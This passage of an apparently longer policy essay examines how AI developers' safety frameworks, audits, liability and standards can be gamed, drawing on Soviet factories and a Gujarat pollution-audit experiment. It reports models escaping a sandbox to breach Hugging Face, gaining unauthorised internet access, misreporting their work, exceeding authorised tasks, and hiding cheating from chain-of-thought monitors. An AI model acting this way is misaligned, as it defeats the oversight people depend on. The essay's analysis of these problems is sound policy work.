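| Expected damage from an accident | $75 million | $15 million |

Compared with the quick test, the thorough test costs the developer $12 million more in expected delay but reduces expected damage by $60 million. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would choose the thorough test, but one that expected to pay for a tenth of it would save only $6 million and so would choose the quick test. Excluding the cost of the testing itself, the two options cost the developer the same when it pays for a fifth of the damage.

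In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was running the relevant monitoring on the escaped model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. This may have been an honest mistake, and one case can't show that the incentive caused it. But a developer is more likely to catch an overestimate than an underestimate, because an overestimate delays a product and gives people a reason to check it.

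### Reading a borderline result

More tests don't necessarily make the decision clearer. Suppose three independent tests each detect a dangerous capability 60 percent of the time when it is present, and each gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time when it isn't. If one positive result is enough to trigger safeguards, the developer catches about 94 percent of dangerous models but also holds up 27 percent of harmless ones. If all three results must be positive, it holds up almost no harmless models but catches only 22 percent of dangerous ones. A group that relies on holistic judgement can choose between these rules after seeing the results.

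Anthropic (2026), explaining a new version of its own framework, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but those tests alone don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

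Anthropic says that it has applied stricter safeguards when a result was unclear. OpenAI has done the same, for instance in February 2026, when it treated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. These decisions are evidence against the simplest incentive argument, that a developer always reads an unclear result in its own favour.

They provide little evidence about expensive safeguards, though. Anthropic activated stricter safeguards in May 2025 and says it could do so at a reasonable cost. It expected the next levels to be much harder and changed its policy before reaching them.

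### When the developer changes the rule

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation when it explained the change to Business Insider.

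Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under its own plans, Anthropic will grade itself on public safety goals that are "not hard commitments." The policy also adds a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in certain circumstances, have outside experts review it. None of its models required that review when the policy came out.

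The policy's main argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because less careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument can be correct, but it depends on how many of the paused company's customers move to less careful competitors. Suppose two developers share a market equally. The careful one would create a risk of 1 percent a year if it served the whole market, and the careless one would create a risk of 4 percent. Together they create a risk of 2.5 percent. If the careful developer pauses and all its customers move to the other, the risk rises to 4 percent. If none of them move, it falls to 2 percent. The pause increases the total risk only if more than a quarter of the careful developer's customers move.

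This simple calculation ignores how a pause might help persuade governments and how much a leading company speeds up its rivals. It also assumes that the developer considering a pause is more careful than the others. Any developer that believes this about itself can make the same argument, and most developers probably believe it.

Anthropic says it considered keeping the old structure and defining the higher danger levels loosely enough to comply easily, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That would have been outright gaming, and harder for outsiders to notice than an open change. Still, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise by an AI company worthless. By 26 May, Anthropic had issued versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. Frequent revision may reflect better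 knowledge, but anyone tracking the company's promises has to keep comparing documents.

OpenAI's framework also says that OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions prevent it from matching the least careful company, but that company can still influence how far OpenAI's standard falls.

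In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the framework's Critical level. It announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, after concluding that its forthcoming Astra model might already have reached that level in cybersecurity. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers its legal duties, including those under the European Union's AI Act. The company still uses the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach, so it can rewrite that framework whenever it likes.

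### Decisions against the developer's own interest

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold* reports that OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and planned to limit access to its hacking abilities. OpenAI also judged its own safeguards good enough for release. The label put OpenAI at a disadvantage, but perhaps a smaller one than it appears, since it also signals to customers that the model is unusually capable.

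Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the new model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had improved at finishing difficult work. By shelving it, OpenAI gave up, for the time being, the chance to advertise a real gain in capability.

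This is probably the best single piece of evidence that a developer will act on an unwelcome result from its own tests. But the reported faults were in the model's behavior, while the framework's thresholds are based on capabilities. The faults would also have harmed customers, who don't want an AI agent to exceed its instructions and then misreport the result, so the developer could have made the same decision for commercial reasons.

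OpenAI's pauses are harder to explain by what customers would notice. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused one kind of training for about two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a gap in the company's network controls and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says this decision was made "at a real competitive cost", though the company gives no figure.

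OpenAI has since adopted *safety cases*, which require stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, and accepts that this will slow releases, according to the Chinese report's summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report.

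These decisions make it hard to argue that safety frameworks and internal tests are just for show. But we can't infer from them how often developers decide against their own interests, because outsiders hear when a company holds back a model but not when it interprets a borderline result generously. The pauses also followed incidents, so they are better evidence of how OpenAI responds to a failure than of how it interprets test results beforehand.

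### A shared threshold

At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on common capability thresholds. It complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. This uncertainty is also a problem for promises that depend on what rivals do. Some promises in Anthropic's policy apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions.

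OpenAI's main suggested measure is *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one half the first time and one eighth the second, its perplexity is 4, because on average it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and permission to go beyond the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model.

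Perplexity gives a continuous measure of progress instead of a verbal description that two committees might interpret differently. But InfoCom reports that Pachocki himself accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as letting a model reason step by step. A developer approaching a limit on perplexity would have an incentive to invest in those techniques. OpenAI has published its perplexity figures despite their commercial sensitivity, but they come from internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

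### Promises of computing power and staff

A developer can also promise inputs to safety work, such as a share of its computing power or staff. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received its promised share.

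A company could have kept this promise while giving the work only a small part of its resources. If it had 100 units of computing power when it made the promise and 1,000 four years later, the promised 20 units would be 2 percent of the later total. Because the company had four years to keep the promise, nobody could easily have shown in the first year that it was behind.

It is also hard to decide what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. If safety effort is measured by headcount, a company with 1,000 employees, 100 of them in safety, can double its measured effort by reclassifying 100 people who already build content filters, without changing anyone's work.

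Promises to commit resources to safety still have an advantage over rewards for good results. An auditor can check this year how a company uses its computing power, whereas a record without disasters takes centuries to become informative. A safety team with a guaranteed budget also doesn't lose money by reporting bad news, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder on a fixed wage doesn't lose money by taking care.

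The advantage is larger when the input is tied to a specific task. OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed, a figure unrelated to the 2023 promise. The monitoring examines every small piece of text that a model processes or produces, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The company can't meet this requirement by relabelling its staff. An auditor with access could check that the monitor is running, but would need separate tests to find out how much it misses.

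### Can an industry's tests be independent of it?

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay by Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that better tests alone won't solve the problem, because the competition and institutional pressures that shape AI models also shape the tests for them. Benchmarks feed into the rewards used in training, so a model can adapt to them without any engineer deciding to cheat. The essay also cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that developers and governments put far more resources into testing before release than into monitoring afterwards. Without that monitoring, they have little evidence of whether the earlier tests still predict anything.

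Gasser and colleagues want institutions that supervise the tests themselves. Evaluators would keep several measures that limit one another rather than combine them into one score. Each measure would expire unless someone showed that it still tracked what it was supposed to. When a measure failed, evaluators would replace it and ask why they had trusted it. Warning signs would include a sudden run of near-perfect scores, or scores that rise without better results in use.

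The essay overstates part of its argument. A model normally doesn't learn from a test while taking it, so people still have to decide whether to train it further. Leaked questions also matter less for tests of dangerous capabilities than for leaderboards. If a model has seen the answers to a test about biological weapons, its score will rise and the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. The more worrying errors come from weak elicitation or from a model that deliberately underperforms. The essay also calls the decay of measures inevitable, but English hospitals faced strong pressure over waiting times for years and still seem to have shortened real waits.

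The best reply is that outsiders can catch a company breaking its word only if the company can't revise the threshold. Anthropic's new policy resembles what the essay recommends in several ways. The company found that its measures were ambiguous, questioned the assumptions behind them, and replaced fixed levels with broader arguments and regular reports. In doing so, it also released itself from a burdensome promise. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company replaced a measure because it was flawed or because it was hard to meet.

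Gasser and colleagues could answer that they call for independent reviews and several evaluators with different incentives, and that a company revising its own policy provides neither. That is a good answer, but it means that much of the benefit comes from independence. An independent inspector can achieve a lot even with a fixed test. For example, the Soviet military agent who scrapped shell cases used the same specifications as the factory department that had passed them.

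### How far the Soviet comparison holds

The Soviet factory's own inspectors answered to a director who had a bonus to earn. This part of the comparison fits AI developers quite well. OpenAI's advisory group consists of company leaders, and top management can reject its recommendations. But OpenAI has more checks on bad decisions than the Soviet factory had. Its employees can ask for a summary of the test results and report suspected violations, and outside assessors have worked inside the company since November 2026.

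AI developers are also under pressure to deliver, as Soviet factory directors were, though the pressure comes from rivals and customers instead of a monthly plan. OpenAI chose to miss its October release date for GPT-6.1 Astra. A Soviet director who chose to delay a batch of pumps would have lost a bonus at once, and would have had little to gain later from customers' goodwill because they were already queuing.

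Kornai argued that Soviet quality was poor largely because buyers could not refuse bad goods. Customers of AI companies can switch to a competitor, so his argument implies that AI developers will do much better on faults that customers notice. But a developer that holds back a dangerous model may lose business to one that doesn't, a problem that both OpenAI and Anthropic cite. Soviet tank factories didn't have this problem, because no other factory took their customers when they held back a faulty tank.

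AI companies also differ from the Soviet factories in Barzel's argument because they have investors who own their future profits. These investors would lose money in a scandal, which gives them a reason to want careful testing, but they can't lose more than their investment. If the developer in the testing example were worth $1 billion, its owners would bear at most a tenth of the cost of a $10 billion accident, and they would still prefer the quick test. Much larger companies could pay for that accident, but a safety framework is meant for harms that could exceed the value of almost any company.

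The comparison therefore works best as a warning about internal inspection. It is a poor guide to the quality of AI products in general, because Soviet buyers had so little choice.

### Whether reputation protects people who aren't customers

Reputation puts pressure on AI developers through customers who can take their business elsewhere. A user whose AI agent misreports its work can switch to another developer. But if an attacker uses the same agent against a hospital and the hospital loses its records, the patients may never have bought anything from the developer, and the attacker, who is the customer, may be satisfied with the agent.

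Outsiders harmed by a company get some protection if its customers, employees or investors care about them, but those groups first have to find out who caused the harm. Volkswagen had competitors, shareholders and a valuable brand, but these didn't protect people who breathed the exhaust fumes while its cheating on emissions tests was still secret.

Hugging Face was not harmed as a customer either, and in its case publicity seems to have helped. It was a well-known technology company, the intrusion could be traced to OpenAI, and the press reported it widely. OpenAI quickly paused some training and made its monitoring compulsory. We can't separate the effect of embarrassment from that of OpenAI's own concern about losing control of its models.

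Other victims would be in a weaker position. If somebody used several AI models to help design a pathogen, investigators might never find out which one the crucial advice came from. Customers then couldn't punish the right company and might blame the whole industry. Careful developers would share the damage to the industry's reputation with careless ones, so every developer would have less reason to pay for thorough tests.

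## Arrangements that reduce gaming

When reputation gives a company too little reason to look for danger, regulators, customers and courts have to supply one. They can change what people measure, who measures it, the minimum standard companies must meet, or who pays for harm. The best evidence is about who measures, and comes from an experiment with polluting factories in India. The other remedies rest mostly on reasoning and examples, and several create a new proxy.

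### Measures that are harder to game

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) lists ways to design better measures and describes how each can fail. It reports no experiments on them, so they are best treated as ideas to try.

The easiest precaution is to ask, before introducing a measure, how people would cheat it. A company planning a bonus for low accident counts would probably realize that a worker might not report a sprained wrist. Manheim warns against answering every possible trick with a new rule. If a school pays teachers for hours in the classroom, they will neglect lesson planning. If it then fixes their planning hours too, they can no longer choose whatever helps their pupils most.

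Adding measures helps when the existing ones leave out important work. If a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, then science, art and sport don't affect it. Adding even a crude measure of art lessons gives the head teacher a reason not to cancel them. Adding measures doesn't help if the same trick raises all of them. For example, pupils who can cheat on a reading test can also cheat on a science test.

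How a bonus combines the measures also matters. A plant manager with ten spare hours might gain 2 points on her records score for each hour of paperwork and 1 point on her maintenance score for each hour of repairs. If her bonus depends on the sum, she spends all ten hours on paperwork and scores 20. If it depends on the lower of the two scores, she spends about 3.3 hours on paperwork and 6.7 on repairs, and both scores come to 6.7. She can no longer make up for neglected repairs with tidy records, but her bonus now depends on whichever score is most reduced by bad luck.

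### Secret and random tests

An agent who understands the goal but doesn't know the measure can raise her score only by working toward the goal. Manheim points out that secrecy doesn't last. People work out what earned last year's reward, and the officials who run the test may leak the measure, especially if they are judged by the results too. Secrecy therefore works best for a test that evaluators use once and replace, like an exam paper.

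Choosing tests at random reduces gaming even when the developer knows how they will be chosen. Suppose a model has a safety problem in each of 100 kinds of situation, and the evaluator can test only 20. If the developer knows which 20, it can fix those and get a perfect score with 80 problems left. If the evaluator draws the 20 at random after the developer has finished, each problem fixed raises the expected score by one percentage point. The developer will still start with the problems that are easiest to fix, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

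Randomness also makes scores noisy. A model that is safe in 80 of the 100 situations would typically score within about 8 points of 80, so a small difference between two developers' scores would mean little. Manheim adds that people often consider random rewards unfair.

Neither remedy works on a model that recognises when it is being tested.

### Weaker rewards and informed judgement

A weaker reward gives the agent less to gain from gaming, as the models of competing tasks and distorted measures imply. Manheim similarly suggests rewarding people for reaching an acceptable level, with nothing extra for exceeding it. A salesperson who has met her target has less reason to steal a colleague's customer than one who earns commission on every sale.

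A limit can turn into a target, though. Manheim cites Steven Shorrock's example of limits on airline crews' duty hours. Once airlines had to measure duty hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as they could, so some crews may now work more than they did before the rule. A limit also gives nobody a reason to do better than it requires.

People can consider things that a formula leaves out. Programmers who review a colleague's work will notice code that she wrote quickly but that nobody else can maintain. But reviews take time and reward flattery, and if only one programmer can be promoted, they also give reviewers a reason to run down a rival. A principal can also wait until the work is done before deciding how much each measure counts, which makes gaming riskier but lets her favour her friends. Manheim would leave only part of the decision until afterwards and give it to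 somebody with no direct involvement. People may also use their judgement half-heartedly, as when Transocean's directors only partly corrected their bonus formula.

OpenAI now relies on judgement to decide whether to train a model. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for a structured, written argument about risk before a developer continues any reinforcement learning (training by reward) run on its most advanced models. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

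According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines, a second person has to look for holes in the argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety, and a head or vice president of research, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run.

Letting any one reviewer veto a run is much stricter than requiring a majority vote. If three reviewers each independently have an even chance of noticing a serious flaw, a majority will stop a flawed run 50 percent of the time, and a single veto will stop it 87.5 percent of the time. But reviewers who read the same documents will tend to miss the same flaws. They also all work for the company, so the veto protects better against carelessness than against a shared wish to continue.

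The guidelines also make safety part of leaders' performance reviews. This gives a leader a personal reason to care about safety, but someone has to judge how safe her training run was. If they judge by the number of incidents found, she benefits from finding fewer.

### Keeping one measure out of the reward

A principal can also keep a measure and attach no reward to it. In Manheim's example, a company uses performance figures to pair its best staff with struggling colleagues rather than to set bonuses, so staff have little reason to inflate the figures. Such a measure can also expose gaming of other measures, as the surveys of English emergency patients did for official waiting times.

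Organisations find it hard to keep using a measure only for diagnosis. British schools test young children's phonics, their ability to connect letters with sounds. The test began as a way to find children at risk of reading problems, but Manheim reports that it quickly became a way to grade teachers and schools. Teachers then had a reason to prepare children for the test, and that preparation makes it less useful for finding the ones who need help.

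AI developers have a measure of this kind in a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A model that is about to cheat sometimes writes that it will, and a monitoring program can look for this. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that its automated graders don't see the chain of thought during training. A grader that saw it could reward reasoning that looked honest, which a model could produce either by being honest or by leaving out the incriminating parts. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

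Hiding a model's reasoning from the graders doesn't fully keep it out of the reward, because people can still choose among models based on it. In a hypothetical example, a developer has 100 candidate models, of which 60 are honest, 30 cheat and say so in their reasoning, and 10 cheat without mentioning it. Discarding every model that mentions cheating reduces the share of cheats from 40 percent to 14 percent (10 of the remaining 70). But a monitor that reads the reasoning could catch three quarters of the cheats before the selection and can't catch any afterwards, so a developer who treats its clean record as proof of honesty would be wrong about one model in seven.

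OpenAI checks how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before release. This is a sensible way to find out whether monitoring still works. But it needs test cases in which the developer already knows the model misbehaved, so the tests can't include cheating that nobody has discovered.

### Who pays the auditor

A well-designed measure is little use if the person taking the measurements wants to please the company. Economists tested a remedy in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where the High Court had introduced compulsory environmental audits in 1996. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

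The audit system had many safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors apparently did not take all the measurements.

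Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for a random half of 473 plants. The experiment lasted two years and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
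- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits *back-checks*.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could check reports against actual conditions in both groups. The first two rows of the table show how many readings of particles in chimney smoke fell just below the legal limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it.

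| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the particle limit, but 59 percent of the back-check readings exceeded it. Auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously good. They even reported readings just under the limit for some plants that were much cleaner, probably because inventing a number cost less than measuring one.

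The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. This seems to have been due more to the new incentives than to more honest auditors joining the scheme. Some firms audited plants under both the old and new rules at the same time, and these firms reported more pollution under the new rules.

Pollution was also lower at the reformed plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the overall difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11. They think the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

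Accurate reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, and the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, which the regulator was most likely to punish severely. It used its harshest measures, a closure warning or cutting off electricity, in under 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70 percent of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit.

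### What the experiment leaves open

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they can't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could accept a higher fee and keep inventing numbers if nobody checked them. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. Random assignment wouldn't be enough if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

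Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants just when the bonus began. The researchers didn't assign the bonus at random, so something else could have changed at the same time. The bonus also relied on a proxy. The formula given in the paper averages the differences between an auditor's readings and the back-checks, so a reading that was too high could cancel out one that was too low.

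Duflo and colleagues estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that two years may be too short to see the engineers who did the back-checks start to collude with the auditors. Plants still knew in advance when the auditor was coming, so they could run their filters that day and switch them off afterwards.

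### How AI audits compare

Gujarat shows that legally requiring audits isn't enough, because its plants had been under that requirement for more than a decade. Illinois SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers from 2028, but if developers choose and pay their auditors, the law will reproduce the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. California's AB 1405 began in 2025 as a bill to have AI auditors enrol with the state and to let people report their misconduct. Enrolment would help customers and regulators identify auditors, but Gujarat's auditors also held official certificates that they could lose, and many still filed false reports.

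The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary, so a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can withdraw from the accord entirely, which a plant in Gujarat could not legally do.

Anthropic and OpenAI also promised that month to let outside evaluators work inside the company, where they could learn far more than an auditor who visits three times a year. OpenAI's training guidelines reportedly promise auditors enough access to check a safety case. But access doesn't make an evaluator independent. A company that invited evaluators in can normally send them away, unless a law or contract prevents it. An evaluator who wants to stay, or to work for another developer, then has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat.

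An industry body could copy some of Gujarat's changes. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Such a body could collect fees from every developer, pay the evaluators from a common fund and assign them at random. No single company could then dismiss an evaluator for an unwelcome report, but the companies together could still replace evaluators who were strict with all of them. A public regulator would therefore be a safer choice to run the fund.

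Back-checks would also need to change for AI evaluations. In Gujarat, a second engineer could check a reading by measuring the same chimney with the same instrument. If one AI evaluator reports that a model can't break into a server and another gets it to do so, the first report was wrong. But if the second evaluator also fails, both may have used poor tools. An accuracy bonus for AI evaluators should therefore reward finding a capability that others missed, not just agreement between evaluators.

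Random assignment is harder when there are only a few developers and qualified evaluators, and evaluators need months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have a lot to learn about a client. A regulator could, for instance, appoint an evaluator for three years and let nobody shorten or extend the term. It could also check whether the fee covers the cost of thorough testing, since low audit prices in Gujarat were a sign that auditors weren't doing the work.

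### When a minimum standard lowers safety

A regulator can use audits to check whether a company meets a standard, but still has to decide which companies the standard covers and how high to set it. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a simple model to show that a weak minimum standard can lower safety instead of raising it.

One company, the developer, builds a general-purpose AI model. Another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Safety is a single number that starts at zero. The developer raises it to a, which costs a², and the specialist then raises it from a to b, which costs (b − a)². The finished product earns b in revenue, because customers pay more for safety. In this version, the two companies always split the revenue equally.

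Without a standard, each extra unit of safety earns the specialist 0.5. Its marginal cost is 2(b − a), so it adds 0.25 to whatever level it receives. The developer knows this, so it expects each unit it adds to raise the final level by one unit, and it also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each company makes 0.50/2 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

Suppose a law requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. If the developer does nothing, the specialist has to do all the work. Its half of the revenue is 0.245 and its cost is 0.49², or about 0.240, so it still makes a small profit and carries on. The developer makes 0.245 without spending anything, more than the 0.1875 it made before, so it stops working on safety and the final level drops to 0.49.

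| Standard | Developer raises safety to | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 for the specialist | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

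Without the standard, a developer that contributes one unit less of safety makes the finished product one unit less safe and loses revenue. The standard requires the specialist to make up the difference. A standard of 0.30 is too low to be worth exploiting, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved. A standard between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, but one of 0.50 or above can't, because any product that meets it is at least as safe as the unregulated one. If the standard were above 2, at least one of the companies would lose money, so they would drop the product.

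In the paper's own example, the companies renegotiate their revenue shares once they know the standard, and safety again falls from 0.50 to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues also prove that, with costs of this form, there is always some weak standard for the specialist that lowers safety, as long as both companies get part of the revenue.

In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both companies make more money than they did without regulation. An informal promise couldn't have achieved this, but a standard for both companies can, because it lets each rely on the other. With only a promise, once the developer had raised safety to 0.50, the specialist would do best by adding only 0.25, for a profit of 0.3125 instead of the 0.25 it would make by keeping its promise. The developer would then make 0.125, less than it makes without any agreement, so it wouldn't go first.

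This may be one reason companies ask for regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that the company wants mandatory national safety requirements based on what AI models can do, and that it will support state laws until Congress acts. OpenAI may want its rivals to bear the same costs. A company may also support a law because it can afford to comply more easily than a smaller competitor, or because it hopes to influence the details. The model doesn't separate these motives.

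The model's biggest limitation is its assumption that the regulator can see the true level of safety and punish any shortfall. If the regulator sees only a test score, the specialist can meet the standard by gaming the test, so even a high standard may fail to raise safety. The exact thresholds also depend on the cost formula. The model is still useful for its general lesson that a law covering only the last company in a chain can give the earlier ones a reason to do less.

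### Making companies pay for harm

Under liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, so nobody has to define safety in advance. The company can look for the cheapest way to prevent harm, and it gains nothing from a good test score that doesn't reduce harm. But courts reintroduce proxies when they ask whether a company took reasonable care, because a company can prepare for that question by producing paperwork.

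Liability gives a company less incentive to take precautions when the harm could exceed what the company can pay, and it weakens the incentive for some precautions more than others. Take a company worth $2 billion whose product has a 2 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage in a year. The expected damage is $200 million, but the company's expected loss is only $40 million. A safeguard that halves the chance of an accident reduces expected damage by $100 million, of which the company saves $20 million. A safeguard that halves the size of the accident, such as a way to shut a model down quickly, reduces expected damage by the same amount but saves the company nothing, because a $5 billion accident would still bankrupt it.

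Compulsory insurance can restore both incentives. A policy that covered the full $10 billion would cost about $200 million a year before the insurer's expenses. If the insurer could verify either safeguard, it could cut the premium to $100 million, and the company would have a reason to spend up to the $100 million a year it saved on that safeguard. If the insurer couldn't tell a careful company from a careless one, the premium would stay at $200 million. The company would have even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because the insurer would pay for the accident.

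Insurers therefore have to inspect their customers, and they have a better reason to be strict than the Soviet state inspectors did, because their own money is at risk. But they also have to rely on proxies. A fire insurer can compare thousands of burnt warehouses with thousands that never caught fire, but nobody has a comparable record for AI disasters. An insurer that gave a discount for a safety certificate would encourage companies to get the certificate, whether or not it reduced the risk. Insurers also can't pay out more than they have, so victims or taxpayers would still bear part of the loss from the largest disasters.

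### Reporting incidents without rewarding silence

Mandatory reporting could supply some of the missing data on incidents. Insurers could then price the risk, and evaluators could check whether models that score well on safety tests cause less harm in use. Regulators and customers would probably also be tempted to rank companies by the number of reports.

Suppose one developer has 20 serious incidents in a year and catches 18 of them through thorough monitoring, while another has 60 and catches 12. If both report everything they find, the more dangerous developer looks safer. If the regulator fines developers for each reported incident, the careful one can cut its fines most cheaply by monitoring less. Companies can also argue about which incidents are serious, as English ambulance services did with the classification of emergency calls.

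A regulator can reduce the hiding of incidents by punishing concealment much more than the incidents themselves. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company $5 million in bad publicity and staff time, and that a hidden incident has a 10 percent chance of being discovered. The penalty for hiding it must then exceed $50 million to make reporting worthwhile. If the regulator also fines the company $20 million for every incident it reports, reporting costs $25 million, and the total penalty for a hidden incident must exceed $250 million. Protecting whistle-blowers can lower the penalty needed by making discovery more likely. If it raised the chance of discovery to 50 percent, a penalty of just over $10 million would be enough without the fine.

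These penalties deter only a company that knows about the incident, so the law also has to require monitoring and records that an auditor can inspect. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this need. The company is to keep unalterable records of what its AI agents do during training, testing and internal use. It is also to warn affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings after investigating a serious case. An auditor could compare a random sample of these records with the incidents the company reported, much as the engineers in Gujarat compared their own readings with the auditors'. OpenAI would still decide which cases were serious and when an investigation was over.

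Under the same guidelines, a training run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This gives staff a strong reason to respond, but the system measures only whether they acknowledged the alert. A tired engineer can click a button and go back to sleep, and a team that keeps losing training time can ask for fewer alerts to count as high priority. To catch either, an auditor would have to check what staff did after a sample of acknowledged alerts and look for downgraded alerts among the lower-priority ones.
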